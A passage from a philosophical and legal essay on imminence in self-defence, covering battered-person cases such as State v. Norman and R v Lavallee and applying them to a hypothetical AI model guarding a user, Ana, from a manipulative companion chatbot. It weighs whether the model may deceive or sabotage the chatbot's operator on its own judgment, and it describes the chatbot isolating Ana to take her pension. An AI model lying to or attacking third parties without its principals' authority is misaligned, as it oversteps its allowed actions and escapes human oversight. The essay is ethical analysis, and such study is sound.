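On this view, Ana's assistant must identify an act of aggression as well as prove necessity. If in week 2 the operator did not yet intend to take Ana's pension, but would as soon as she mentioned its size, her assistant would be in B's position, and Ferzan would not let it harm the operator, however reliable its prediction.

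If the operator already has a plan, week 2 is still doubtful, because the chatbot has only flattered Ana and nobody has tried to take anything. One could reply that flattery delivered according to the plan is already a step towards the pension, and the Model Penal Code's test for attempts gives that reply some support. Week 4 is a better candidate. The chatbot is now turning Ana against the one person who checks her finances, which is more like walking to the water hole with rat poison than like being an unsuspecting friend. But the hiker had tried to kill before, and the operator has no such record with Ana. (It is a further question whether persuasion can be an attack, and whether the aggressor would be the chatbot or only its operator.)

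### Imminence as a limit on private force

George Fletcher, a theorist of criminal law, bases the imminence requirement on the role of the state. People who live under a government leave it to settle their conflicts instead of using force themselves. If there is time, the legislature can decide whose interests should prevail, and the police can step in. Neither can act when danger is imminent, so the individual regains the right to defend herself. Until then, she lacks the authority to use force against the danger, even if she is right about it. In the eighteenth century, Blackstone gave the related reason that legal action afterwards is not an adequate remedy for a violent injury.

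*Self-Defense, Imminence, and the Battered Woman* (2011) likewise calls the imminence rule "political, not moral". It defends the rule as an important limit on the citizen's right to use force, even for victims of repeated domestic abuse who kill during a lull. The chapter appears with comments by other criminal law scholars, including one titled "In Defense of the Proxy Thesis", and a reply.

The political view has a good answer to Christopher's test. The defender guessed correctly that an attack was coming, but he had no authority to act on his guess. We think the same about a vigilante who happens to punish the right man.

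Benjamin Zipursky has pointed out that Fletcher's argument justifies self-defence when danger is imminent, which hardly anyone had doubted, but does not rule it out earlier, because the state can fail people long before then. An abused woman, for example, may call the police many times and get no protection. Ferzan therefore thinks that Fletcher's view is really a necessity argument. If the right to use force depends on the state's being unable to help, proof that the police have failed should be enough for a jury to consider self-defence, however distant the next attack.

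A defender of the political view can reply that it matters who decides that the state has failed. If every citizen could act on her own judgment that the police were useless, the rule would restrain almost nobody. International lawyers have a similar worry about early strikes, because a frightened government would be judging its own case. But a court can review a citizen's judgment afterwards. Ferzan notes that in criminal law a jury, not the police, conducts this review, whereas the United Nations would be ruling on its own failure. The political argument therefore supports a firm duty to try the authorities first, but it is less convincing as a ban on early defence by people the authorities have already turned away.

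For Ana's assistant, this position is the strictest in the early weeks. In weeks 2 and 4 there is time to go to the police or a financial regulator, so the assistant should help Ana do that, or do it itself if she has given permission. It may harm the operator only when no public authority could act in time, which might not be until the last minutes before the transfer in week 8. The verdict for week 4 could change if the authorities had already refused to help, or if the operator were somewhere they could not reach.

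The political view also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on the evidence about Ana. The private company that built the assistant may compete with the chatbot's operator. Even an accurate assistant would be judging a rival's intentions and enforcing its own verdict. If the assistant reports the evidence to a regulator, someone without a stake can decide.

### Steinhoff's defensive emergency

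Steinhoff agrees with Ferzan that force against a merely potential threat is not self-defence, but he thinks she overlooks other possible justifications. German law has one, which he translates as "justifying defensive emergency", for force against human threats that are not imminent or ongoing attacks. American and English law have no equivalent. Steinhoff thinks this tempts lawyers, judges and juries who sympathise with someone who defended herself early to stretch self-defence to cover her.

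Steinhoff's case for keeping imminence and necessity apart starts with what "necessary" means. Many critics of imminence assume that force is necessary only if nothing milder would have worked. Steinhoff gives the example of a cowboy who sees in a mirror that a hired killer is about to shoot him from behind. He spins round and kills the man. It later turns out that the killer had a rare condition and would have fled in panic if anyone had said "Boo". The shooting was not necessary in the critics' sense, but it would be absurd to call it unjustified.

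Steinhoff also argues that it would be unfair to make people under attack use the taser when it is slightly riskier for them. If the same man attacked every day and the defender always used the taser, the attacker would suffer some unpleasant shocks, but the defender would eventually be killed.

If this generous version of necessity applied to people who have not attacked anyone, it would let a person kill a suspected future enemy to avoid a one per cent risk. Steinhoff therefore holds that it applies only when an attack is imminent or ongoing. Someone who acts earlier, in a defensive emergency, cannot insist on the safest means for herself, and the harm she does must pass a stricter proportionality test. The person she harms may also be permitted to fight back, unlike an attacker facing justified self-defence.

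Supporters of the necessity view usually offer an example in which someone may kill early, but Steinhoff can often agree and call the case an emergency. To answer him, they would have to show that the defender may use as much force as she could against an imminent attack, all else being equal, and that the target may not resist. Allhoff's example of Albert in the cell shows neither.

The permission to fight back is the hardest part to accept. Steinhoff departs from the standard German commentaries here, one of which objects that the legal order would contradict itself if it permitted both force and resistance to that force. He replies that there is no logical contradiction, and he seems to be right, since two boxers may both hit each other. But there is also a moral worry. Suppose a man plans to murder his business partner on Friday, and the partner, who has no other way to stop him, attacks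 him on Monday. It seems wrong that the man may shoot back just because he had not started yet. In one place Steinhoff claims only that the emergency justification is compatible with both sides using force, so he could perhaps deny a culpable plotter permission to resist. But then the plotter's guilt, rather than the timing of his attack, would determine whether he may resist.

In Ana's case, this position requires a milder response. In week 2, a truthful warning is available and likely to work, so the assistant has no need to lie to the operator. In week 4, the permitted response depends on whether turning Ana against her sister is already an attack. If it is, the assistant may choose the safest effective defence for Ana, within generous limits of proportionality. If it is only preparation, giving the operator a false figure for her savings might be acceptable after warnings had failed,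 but crippling the operator's systems probably would not be. The operator might also be entitled to respond, for example by blocking the assistant from its service.

A milder response may leave Ana's pension somewhat less safe. Steinhoff notes that a defender is always free to accept extra risk for her attacker's sake. But an assistant would be accepting that risk with Ana's money, so it should ask her first if it can.

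### Where the positions agree

All four positions would let the captive act before his last morning, but for different reasons. Robinson thinks the captive needs to act by then, and Ferzan points to the continuing kidnapping. On Fletcher's reasoning, the captive may act because no police officer can reach the locked room in time. Steinhoff regards the captivity itself as an attack on his liberty. The best-known example in the debate therefore does little to decide it. Ha's case doesn't help decide it either, because he never went to the police and so none of the positions supports him.

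They also agree about week 2 of Ana's case. On the facts given, none would clearly let the assistant harm the operator, and none permits manipulating Ana herself, in week 2 or later, because she poses no threat.

Rosen's jury instruction would make a reasonable working rule for an assistant. Under it, the assistant would do no defensive harm before a threat was imminent unless it had substantial evidence that waiting would leave Ana unprotected. An assistant has more reason to accept this rule than a single frightened person does, because it may apply the same policy to many users. Suppose one in a hundred flattering companion chatbots is part of a plan to take someone's pension. An assistant that attacked every operator whose chatbot behaved like Ana's in week 2 would be wrong 99 times out of 100. The figure is invented, but flattery is common and an assistant will rarely see the operator's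 plan.

By week 4 the assistant would need much the same evidence on any of the four views. It should be able to show what the chatbot had done, which milder steps had failed, whom Ana or the assistant had asked for help, and why waiting another week would make things worse. The views still differ on an operator who has not yet formed a plan to take Ana's pension but certainly will. If nothing else could save the pension, Allhoff would let the assistant act against that operator now. Ferzan would forbid it, Fletcher would send the assistant to the authorities, and Steinhoff might allow something mild.

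## Battered-person cases and continuing threats

Courts face the problem of early defence more often in battered-person cases than in cases where a kidnapper announces the date of a killing, which are rare outside law books. In these battered-person cases, someone who has lived with a violent partner for years kills him while he is asleep or walking away. The person who kills is usually a woman, and she faces a continuing threat, meaning a danger that persists between separate harmful acts and could turn into harm at any time.

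Ana's case looks broadly similar. The chatbot talks to her on many separate evenings, most of the conversations are harmless in themselves, and the serious loss comes late. If a battered woman may act during a lull in the abuse, perhaps Ana's assistant may act during a lull that lasts a week. But the battered woman is defending herself, usually by killing, while the assistant would be defending someone else by much milder means.

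### State v. Norman

Judy Norman, thirty-nine, shot her husband of almost twenty-five years, J.T. Norman, in Rutherford County, North Carolina, on 12 June 1985. The Supreme Court of North Carolina summarized the testimony she and her witnesses gave at trial in *State v. Norman* (1989). They testified that J.T. began to abuse her about five years into the marriage. He struck her with various objects, put cigarettes out on her skin, and made her bark like a dog and eat pet food from the bowl. He did not work, so he forced her into prostitution and beat her if she brought home too little. She had left several times, but each time he found her, took her home and beat her. He often threatened to kill her.

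His violence got worse over the last three days. On the night of 10 June he attacked her at a motorway rest area where he had sent her to work as a prostitute. A patrolman arrested him for drunk driving on the way home, but Judy had her mother get him out of jail in the morning, and he beat her again. Sheriff's deputies came to the house that evening and told her they could not arrest him without a warrant. She said he would kill her if she had him arrested. Within an hour she had taken a bottle of pills, and J.T. was telling the paramedics to let her die. At the hospital she told a therapist several times that she should kill him for what he had done to her.

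The next day she went to a mental health centre to discuss having him committed. When she told J.T. this might happen, he said he would see them coming and cut her throat before they got to him. She also went to the social services office to ask for welfare benefits, but he followed her there and made her come home. In the evening he lay down on the bed and made her lie on the concrete floor. After he fell asleep, the grandchild she was minding began to cry, and she carried the baby to her mother's house nearby so the crying would not wake him. She looked in her mother's purse for painkillers and found a pistol. She walked back, pointed it at the back of J.T.'s head and pulled the trigger, but the pistol jammed. She fixed it and shot him, felt that he was still breathing, and shot him twice more.

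The prosecution charged Judy with first-degree murder. The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter. The judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In 1988 the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. It thought a jury could have regarded J.T.'s sleep as "but a momentary hiatus in a continuous reign of terror", and the shooting as Judy's first opportunity to protect herself.

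The Supreme Court reversed that decision, with Justice Mitchell writing for the majority. North Carolina allowed deadly force only to a person who reasonably believed that she needed it to escape imminent death or great bodily harm. Mitchell took "imminent" to mean a danger that she had to meet instantly and could not guard against by calling for help. J.T. had been asleep for some time, and Judy had walked to another house and back, so Mitchell thought she had ample time to try something else. A psychologist had testified that Judy believed her death was inevitable, but Mitchell replied that "inevitable" does not mean "imminent". Judge Mannheimer later made the same point about Ha. Mitchell added that J.T. had never given Judy an injury that came close to killing her, so she might not have been entitled to kill him even if the next beating had been seconds away.

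Justice Martin dissented, arguing that Judy did not need a looser rule and that a jury should have decided whether she met the existing one. In his view, imminence depended not only on how soon the harm would come but also on what a person of ordinary firmness would have believed in Judy's circumstances, and there was evidence that she never felt safe, even while J.T. slept. He also thought a jury could have found a single continuing assault, lasting hours, three days or twenty years.

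Mitchell's claim that Judy had ample time is the least convincing part of his opinion. In little more than a day, she had spoken to sheriff's deputies, a therapist, a mental health centre and a welfare office, and J.T. was still at home giving her orders. But she was in her mother's house with the baby when she picked up the gun, and Martin doesn't explain why she could not have stayed there overnight, though he would presumably answer that J.T. always came to fetch her.

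North Carolina has kept the rule. Seven years later, in *State v. Grant*, another woman asked the state Supreme Court to overrule *Norman*, and it refused. Justice Parker, who had written the Court of Appeals' opinion in Judy's favour, had since joined the Supreme Court. She agreed with the result and noted that the precedent bound her.

### R v Lavallee

The Supreme Court of Canada reached the opposite result in *R. v. Lavallee* (1990), a year after *Norman*. Morris and Pilon (1990) give the facts in *The Battered Wife Defence*, a paper for the Canadian Parliament. Lyn Lavallee had lived with Kevin Rust for three or four years, and between 1983 and 1986 she went to hospital several times with injuries including a broken nose. On 30 August 1986 they held a party at their house, where a friend saw Rust chasing her while she pleaded with him to leave her alone. Later she fired a rifle at him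 twice, missing once and then hitting him in the back of the head as he was leaving the room. She told the arresting officer that Rust had said he would kill her when everyone had left if she did not kill him first.

Lavallee did not testify. A psychiatrist told the jury that Rust's violence had left her feeling trapped and worthless, and that she shot him because she believed he would kill her. The jury acquitted her. The Manitoba Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because it thought the jury should not have heard the psychiatrist, but the Supreme Court restored the acquittal.

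Canada's Criminal Code did not say that the danger had to be imminent. Judges had added that requirement, and Justice Bertha Wilson thought they did so because a long gap between an assault and the response to it raises a suspicion of revenge. She accepted this reasoning for ordinary cases, such as a bar fight between two men, but not for a woman whose partner has beaten her for years. Such a woman may be able to tell that violence is coming when an outsider could not. She will also usually lose a hand-to-hand fight, so making her wait until the assault is under way would sentence her to "murder by installment". Like LaFave, Wilson used the example of a hostage whose captor has announced when he will kill him. She thought the hostage could reasonably kill the captor before then if he got the chance.

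This reasoning would have helped Judy Norman, but the facts of the two killings differed. Rust was awake and had just threatened to kill Lavallee, and a neighbour heard a woman screaming and what sounded like a beating between the first and second shots. A jury could have acquitted Lavallee under a fairly traditional rule. Morris and Pilon expected the new defence to succeed only rarely, and Wilson herself warned that battered women may also kill for reasons other than self-defence.

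Canada's Parliament later rewrote the law of self-defence. Since 2013, judges and juries deciding whether a defender acted reasonably have had to consider how imminent the threatened force was, along with factors such as the history of the relationship and whether the defender had other ways to respond. The defence can therefore succeed even if the threatened force was not imminent.

### Continuing danger in German law

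German law distinguishes between a present attack and a present danger, which the North Carolina judges treated together. Self-defence requires a present attack, so it does not apply against a sleeping man. The rules on emergencies require only a present danger. German courts accept that a continuing danger (*Dauergefahr*) can be present even though nobody knows when the harm will come, if it is so urgent that people have to act now to avert it. The standard example is a building that may collapse tonight or next month.

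In 2003 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this doctrine to a woman who had shot her sleeping husband after years of severe violence. He counted as a present danger because he might have attacked her again at any time after he woke. But the court did not hold that the killing was justified. The general emergency justification requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the harmed one, and the judges would not say that her life substantially outweighed his.

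The judges instead considered whether she could be excused. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty that she could not have averted in any other way. The judges thought that a woman in her position could ordinarily have gone to the police or a refuge. But she might still escape punishment if she had wrongly believed that nobody could help her and could not have avoided that mistake. The trial court had not considered this properly, so the Federal Court sent the case back.

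Steinhoff's "defensive emergency" would go further, because it would justify the act rather than excuse it. German lawyers disagree about whether it can ever justify killing. The doctrine of continuing danger answers only the objection that the threat was too far off. The defender still has to show that she had no alternative, and a court still has to decide whether her act was justified or merely excused.

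### Three arguments that courts run together

The Court of Appeals in Norman called J.T.'s sleep both a hiatus in a reign of terror and Judy's first opportunity to protect herself. These are separate points, as is Wilson's remark about predicting violence, and a reader can accept any one of the three without the others.

**No later safe chance.** On this argument, a woman who waits for the next beating will be unable to resist it, so she has to act while her partner is asleep or has his back turned. This is the last window of opportunity again, except that the opportunity recurs. J.T. would presumably have slept the following night as well. Judy could not show that 12 June was her last chance, and the Court of Appeals called it only her first. A better version of the argument is that each extra day exposed her to another attack that she could not resist and that might have killed her. That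 is a good reason not to wait for a better moment to defend herself, but it does not show that she had to shoot him, because she might have been able to escape while he slept. Whether she had to shoot him depends on whether leaving or calling the police would have worked.

Martin suggests treating the abuse as one continuing attack, which makes it unnecessary to predict the next attack because the present one has not ended. Ferzan and Steinhoff could both accept an argument of this kind, as they do for the kidnapper's captive. It is more plausible in Norman than it might seem, because J.T. controlled Judy even when he wasn't hitting her. While he slept, she was on the floor because he had ordered her there, and she had not eaten for three days because he had forbidden it.

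The majority had a precedent against this. George Mize had hidden for most of a day from an enemy who was looking for him, then went to the man's trailer that night, woke him and shot him. The court had treated that as a new confrontation, which Mize himself began. Martin replied that a battered wife has not started a new confrontation, because she never escaped the old one. This seems right about Judy's home life, but it leaves a problem of proportionality. If the attack that continued through the night consisted of humiliation, hunger and confinement, killing J.T. had to be proportionate to those wrongs. Justifying the killing as a response to a threat of death again requires predicting what he would have done when he woke.

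The victim has seen her partner's moods many times, so her prediction of violence deserves more trust than a stranger's. But a reliable prediction does not by itself show that she must act early. A strong man whose smaller partner punches him every Friday can be sure the punch is coming and still wait until Friday to block it.

In Norman, J.T. had beaten Judy for twenty years, so it was nearly certain that he would beat her again. The record gave much less support to a prediction that he would kill her this time, because he had made many threats to kill her over those years and not carried them out. But he was angrier that week than the witnesses had ever seen him, he had tried to stop paramedics from saving her life, and he had just threatened to cut her throat. A jury could have weighed all of this. Mitchell was too quick to call it "subjective speculation", given that several witnesses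 had watched it happen.

Expert testimony made the third argument more confusing. The American psychologist Lenore Walker described a "battered woman syndrome", which courts and lawyers came to treat mainly as a set of effects on the victim: depression, low self-esteem, and "learned helplessness", a belief that nothing she does will change her situation. Walker also described a cycle in which tension builds, the man becomes violent, and he then apologises and is loving for a time. Lawyers used this testimony to explain why women stay and why their fears are reasonable.

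But Schopp, Sturgis and Sullivan (1994), in *Battered Woman Syndrome, Expert Testimony, and the Distinction Between Justification and Excuse*, found little or no support in the research for some of the features that courts relied on most. They also point out a conflict in the strategy. The defence wants the jury to find the woman's belief reasonable, and argues for this partly by saying that abuse has impaired her psychologically. If she wrongly thinks that she cannot escape, that may excuse her, but it is hardly a reason to trust her judgement of the danger. (This is the Robert Schopp who invented the two hikers in the desert.)

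Schopp and colleagues would rather have juries hear about the relationship itself: what the man did, what he threatened, and what happened when the woman sought help. Canadian judges moved in a similar direction in a 1998 opinion in *Regina v. Malott*. They warned that the syndrome was becoming a new stereotype of the battered woman, and told courts to ask whether the woman acted reasonably in light of her experiences, whether or not she had a syndrome.

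### How far would the rule spread?

Mitchell feared that a looser rule could not be limited to cases as moving as Judy Norman's. He thought it would let wives kill abusive husbands whenever it was convenient, based on their own testimony about what the husbands might do later. "Homicidal self-help" would become a lawful solution to domestic violence, and perhaps the easiest. He also cited a 1986 article by Cathryn Rosen (not the Rosen who proposed the jury instruction), which suggested that a relaxed rule could in principle extend to any defendant who testified that she believed killing was necessary and proportionate to some threat.

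Prisoners would be an obvious next group. Schroeder, who stabbed his sleeping cellmate, Riggs, in Nebraska, could have used all three arguments. He could not leave the cell, he was unlikely to win a fight once Riggs woke, and he knew Riggs's habits. In a violent prison, many men could say the same of one another, and each would have a reason to strike first at night.

A defender of the looser rule might accept part of this, since it isn't obvious that a prisoner with no safe alternative deserves less protection than a wife. The objection is more damaging to a rule that depends only on what the defendant believed, which Martin did not propose. He still required the belief to be reasonable and the force not to be excessive, and he pointed out that invented evidence is a risk in every self-defence trial. But a rule also affects people who never come to trial, and a frightened prisoner deciding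 what to do at 1 a.m. will not apply it as carefully as a jury would.

Charles Ewing estimated in 1987 that two-thirds of killings by battered women took place outside a confrontation. Holly Maguigan, a law professor, disputed this in *Battered Women and Self-Defense* (1991). She reviewed American appeal court opinions covering 223 killings and classed about 75 per cent as confrontations. About 8 per cent involved a sleeping man. Part of the gap between the two estimates may come from definitions, since a killing like Lavallee's, a few minutes after a beating, could be classed either way.

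Appeals are not a representative sample of cases. American prosecutors cannot appeal against an acquittal, so the appeal opinions Maguigan studied leave out women acquitted at trial. Those women had probably killed during an attack more often than the women who were convicted, so her figure of 75 per cent may be too low. Her count also leaves out people who pleaded guilty and did not appeal, and including them could raise or lower the figure.

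If Maguigan is roughly right, Norman is a poor guide to what usually happens to battered women who kill. She concluded that many of them lost because trial judges misapplied existing law. A judge who thinks of every battered woman's claim as a sleeping-husband case may refuse to let a jury consider self-defence even when the man was coming at her. Redefining "imminent" would do little to fix that. Maguigan's count also suggests that Mitchell's fear is somewhat exaggerated, because a looser rule would directly affect only a small minority of cases. But we can't use her count to predict how many more such cases there would be if the law changed.

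### Reform in Queensland and elsewhere

Several legislatures have changed the rule for abusive relationships instead of leaving it to judges. In the Australian state of Victoria, for example, the law provides that where family violence is in issue, a person may believe that force is necessary even though the harm she is responding to is not immediate. Western Australia goes further and allows defence against a harmful act that is not imminent, whether or not the people involved have a relationship.

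Queensland has had a narrower law. Its Criminal Code ties self-defence to an assault, which makes the defence hard to use for someone who kills during a lull in the violence. A separate provision, in force since 2010, covers a person who kills an abusive partner to save herself from death or grievous bodily harm, but it can only reduce murder to manslaughter, however necessary the killing was.

The Queensland Law Reform Commission completed a review of these and other defences in December 2025, and its report reached Parliament in April 2026. The Commission recommended allowing self-defence to cover harm that is not imminent when the person is in an abusive relationship. It also recommended that "serious harm" include cumulative and psychological harm. These recommendations will become law only if Parliament enacts them.

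The first proposal concerns timing and would stop a court from rejecting the defence merely because J.T. was asleep. The second would let a jury judge the gravity of his abuse by adding up twenty years of smaller injuries and their effect on Judy Norman's mind. Mitchell looked for a single injury that had nearly killed her and did not find one, but a jury that considered the accumulated harm might reach a different view of how much she had to lose. Neither proposal would by itself show that she had no alternative to shooting him.

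In December 2024 the government asked the Law Commission to review the law of homicide in England and Wales, including the defences available to victims of domestic abuse who kill. English courts accept that a person who is about to be attacked need not wait for the first blow. A person who kills during a lull in the abuse has more often had to rely on a partial defence, such as loss of control, which reduces murder to manslaughter. Since 2010 the loss of control has not had to be sudden, which helps people whose fear builds up slowly. But the defence still depends on a loss of self-control, so it does not fit a woman who calmly decided that she had no other way to survive.

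### Comparing the abuse cases with Ana's

Suppose again that the assistant is considering giving the operator a false report about Ana's savings, and justifying it by analogy with Norman and Lavallee. The analogy is good in some respects, but Ana's chatbot is not violent, and nobody is proposing to kill its operator.

A pause in the chatbot's messages differs from J.T.'s sleep, which mattered because Judy was likely to lose if she resisted him while he was awake. The assistant can contradict the chatbot as safely during a conversation as between conversations. Persuading Ana may get harder over time. If she trusts the assistant a little less each week, its chances fall steadily, whether or not the chatbot is sending messages. The assistant therefore has no special reason to act during a pause.

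Isolation is a closer match. J.T. frightened Judy's relatives into putting up with what he did, and fetched her back when she looked for help. The chatbot turns Ana against her sister. In both cases, before the worst harm happens, the victim loses the people who might have protected her. But Ana, unlike Judy, doesn't know what is happening to her. Her sister is still willing to help and has no reason to be afraid. One honest phone call might repair the damage, which was never possible with Judy's family.

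The evidence of past acts also differs. Judy had scars to show the jury, and her daughter, her daughter's boyfriend and even J.T.'s best friend had seen him abuse her. In week 4, the operator has taken nothing from Ana. Her assistant has a complete record of the messages, which is more than most courts get, but the messages contain only flattery. Evidence that the same operator had emptied other users' pensions after similar conversations would be much stronger, and comparable to J.T.'s earlier violence, though with other victims. The small payment in week 6 would add some evidence, but many honest services also charge small sums.

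Ana is much freer to leave. She can close the app, and nobody will force her back to it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a woman does not lose her right of self-defence by staying with her abuser, and Ana likewise should not lose her claim to protection because she keeps talking to the chatbot. But a defensive act must still be necessary, and as long as Ana could block the chatbot or delay the transfer, the assistant should help her do so. Her attachment to the chatbot may make leaving hard, but it may also mean that she wants to stay for her own reasons, so the assistant can't assume she is trapped.

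The stakes are lower on both sides. Losing a pension could ruin Ana's old age, but it is not death or great bodily harm, and no court in these cases would have let her kill to prevent it. The operator faces only a lie. Mitchell was so strict partly because killing is the most extreme form of self-defence and a mistaken killing can't be corrected, whereas the assistant could correct a false figure the next day. This makes early action less objectionable than it was in Norman. A lie is still harmful, especially if the assistant applies the same policy to many users.

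The biggest difference is that a third party acts. After the overdose, Judy's mother was so afraid that J.T. would kill them all that she moved a pistol from Judy's sister's purse to her own, which is why it was there the next evening. If she had shot J.T. in his sleep herself, she could have argued that his abuse was one continuing attack and that she was stopping it. If she had instead argued that she might not have a later chance to stop him, the prosecutor would have asked why she did not keep Judy at her house. She also knew plenty about J.T. but lacked Judy's daily experience of his moods. She would probably have had a harder case than Judy, and a stranger would have had a harder one still.

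Evidence about learned helplessness might excuse Judy, but it would not excuse a neighbour who shot J.T., just as Ana's state of mind cannot excuse her assistant. The German excuse covers someone who acts to protect a relative or another person close to them, but not someone who acts to protect a stranger. The assistant also has time to check its evidence, so its mistakes are harder to excuse than those of a terrified person at night.

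*Clear and Present Danger* (2017), a post on a Maryland appellate law blog, describes the case of Karla Porter, who had her husband killed by a hired man. The state's highest court had to decide what an imminent threat is for a battered spouse, and it allowed Porter to argue imperfect self-defence even though someone else did the killing. This partial defence reduces murder to manslaughter if the defendant honestly but unreasonably believed that she had to kill. The decision helps Porter because of what she believed, but it doesn't obviously help the man she hired, who was in no danger from her husband. Ana's assistant is more like him than like Porter in that respect. An important difference is that Ana, unlike Porter, may not want the help.

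### What is left for the assistant

The argument from the lack of a later safe chance carries over best, because it does not depend on the defender's fear or physical weakness. The assistant can make it if there is good evidence that Ana will soon stop listening and that nothing milder will then protect her pension. But the assistant has more ways to keep its options open than Judy Norman had. In week 2, while Ana still trusts it, it could ask her to arrange a delay on large transfers, or to give standing consent, which is advance permission for specified counter-influence under specified conditions. An assistant that skipped these steps could hardly claim in week 7 that it had run out of time unexpectedly. Ana would still need protection, but the assistant's failure would be a good reason to give the decision to somebody else.

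The argument from one continuing attack applies to an influence campaign only if something wrongful continues through the pauses between messages. Judy stayed on the floor because J.T. had threatened her, whereas Ana keeps away from her sister because she believes what the chatbot told her. A further argument is needed to show that causing such a belief is an attack that lasts until she gives it up. In one way, a campaign fits the argument better than a violent marriage does, since its messages may follow a single plan, while J.T. seems to have hit Judy whenever he was drunk and angry. Some countries now make coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship, a crime in itself, which suggests that the law can treat a series of acts as one wrong, at least between partners or relatives.

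Wilson's version of the argument from reliable prediction does not apply to Ana's case. Wilson trusted the battered woman's prediction because the woman had learned to read her partner, but in Ana's case the victim is the one person who sees no danger. The assistant would have to base its forecast on its own record of how often it has raised the same alarm about other chatbots and how often it was right.

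## When gradual influence counts as an attack

Imminence covers attacks that have begun as well as attacks that are about to begin. A woman who is being strangled may therefore fight back at once, without having to predict anything or wait until she loses consciousness. If the chatbot's campaign is an attack in this sense, Ana's assistant does not need to predict how soon the transfer will come. By then the attack would have been under way for weeks, and the loss of the pension would be its final stage.

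This argument needs two more premises. The first is that manipulation wrongs its target even before it causes further harm. Otherwise, there would be nothing to resist in the early weeks. The second is that connected manipulative acts form a single attack, which continues even when Ana and the chatbot are not talking.

### Wrongs that come before the loss

Irving's manipulation of Tonya supports the first premise. He keeps her away from an abusive partner, so she is better off, but something in what he does still seems wrong. Similarly, a burglar who walks round a house and leaves without taking anything has wronged the owner, even if the owner never finds out. If the chatbot turns Ana against her sister with a lie, Ana has a complaint whether or not she loses any money.

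Still, many small wrongs are not attacks. A colleague who pretends to have enjoyed your talk has not attacked you. Steinhoff treats an attack as a violation of rights, so the argument depends on a right not to be manipulated. Such a right is more plausible against a lie about Ana's sister than against an insincere compliment about her cooking. Even if the compliments violate her rights, the violation is slight, and a proportionate defence would be very mild.

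A dispute about captives suggests a way round this. Steinhoff counts captivity itself as an attack, but McMahan objects that a brief captivity is not enough to justify killing. If a gang locks a family in their home and plans to kill them the next day, the planned deaths must be part of what justifies killing the gang. Steinhoff agrees. He thinks the severity of an attack depends partly on the harm it threatens, but that this harm adds to the severity only if it is part of an attack that has already begun.

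If he is right, and if the flattery is part of an attack on Ana's pension, the assistant may weigh the pension as well as the flattery. It then does not need to predict when the loss will come, but it still has to show evidence that the operator is after the pension.

### Attacks with pauses in them

Steinhoff thinks that if gunmen surround your house, you may shoot them even while they pause for a cup of tea between volleys. He does not think the same of a soldier asleep in a forest 30 kilometres away, even if the soldier is determined to shoot you tomorrow. But if a soldier has fired a missile that will take an hour to arrive, and he could destroy it in flight by pressing a button, Steinhoff counts him as attacking you for the whole hour, even if he falls asleep.

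Some influence campaigns are much like the missile. Suppose the operator sets up the chatbot to get Ana's pension and leaves it to run. The chatbot will keep working towards the transfer unless somebody switches it off, though the operator may never think about Ana again. On Steinhoff's reasoning, the operator seems to be attacking her throughout, even while everyone is asleep. If a member of the operator's staff instead decided each Monday whether to continue, the pauses would be more like the soldier's night in the forest. So there is a stronger case for treating a more automated campaign as one continuous attack, which is odd but probably right.

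### Small steps without a decisive one

The operator might reply that the campaign is not an attack because no single message does any harm. Ana is about as well off after each conversation as she was before it. Philosophers have studied arguments of this form using thought experiments about imaginary machines.

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) concerns a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1000. Once a week he may move it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move it down. He cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, so each week it seems sensible to take the money. At setting 1000 he is $10 million richer, but in permanent pain so bad that he would give all the money back to be rid of the device.

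White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, compares this to a man passing a doughnut shop on his way to the train. One more doughnut will make practically no difference to his health, however many he has already eaten, and he can reason the same way tomorrow. The usual advice is to choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. White agrees that this is useful but thinks it does not explain the man's mistake. A man who never made a plan and just assumed he would stop in time has clearly gone wrong when he reaches 1000, even though he has broken no plan.

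White discusses a theory by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who argue that the mistake is in the whole pattern of choices. Someone who wants to write a good book does not have to write on any particular day, but if she never writes there will be no book. Similarly, the man's series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice is. White finds this incomplete. He would judge each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable for the man to make at the outset, whether or not he made any.

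Some philosophers, such as Duncan MacIntosh, draw the opposite lesson. He argues that a man who really has these preferences should carry on to setting 1000, since no move leaves him worse off than he was just before it. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, rejects that reasoning, though she thinks people usually misdescribe the puzzle. Most readers will at least agree with her that he should stop before setting 1000.

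Ana's evenings have the same structure. Each conversation is pleasant and does her almost no harm, and she could stop after any of them. There may be no single decisive message for her assistant to wait for. But Quinn's man does this to himself and knows the terms, so his case shows only that a series can be bad without a decisive step, not that anyone has wronged him.

Derek Parfit's torturer examples are a better guide to wrongdoing. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) restates them. A thousand Traditional Torturers each press a button that gives their own victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks for eight hours. Each shock is imperceptible alone, but together they cause agony. The thousand Harmless Torturers have rewired the buttons so that each one sends a single shock to every victim. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has a perceptible effect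 on anyone. Parfit thought the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as the Traditional ones.

A campaign by a single operator resembles traditional torture, which is much easier to judge than the case of the Harmless Torturers. One party is responsible for all the small effects on one victim, and it would be absurd for the operator to defend them one at a time. The Harmless Torturers are the better comparison if several companies are each pushing Ana slightly towards the same bad decision. Parfit's examples do not settle when the attack begins, because his shocks are simultaneous, whereas the chatbot's messages arrive over eight weeks.

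McMahan assumes that each shock is just barely perceptible and asks what a rescuer may do to the torturers. He thinks the answer depends partly on how much suffering the rescue would prevent. If she can stop only one Harmless Torturer, she might be allowed to break his fingers but not to kill him, because the victims would suffer almost as much without his contribution. If she must either kill all thousand torturers or let them all press their buttons, he thinks she may kill them.

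Something similar should hold for much milder measures. Deceiving the operator to stop one message out of forty would achieve very little, so the assistant could not justify it by pointing to the whole pension. Falsely reporting Ana's savings would be easier to justify if it made the operator give up the campaign.

McMahan also considers whether people can escape liability by dividing up the work. He imagines a thousand people who each give the same victim one small shock, and concludes that killing any of them would be disproportionate, even though they divided the shocks to avoid liability. Helen Frowe's view implies the opposite, because she would judge each of them by the harm they cause together. McMahan's conclusion would give little protection to an operator who ran the campaign through forty separate accounts, because one party would still be behind all forty.

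### Why "no single message made a difference" fails

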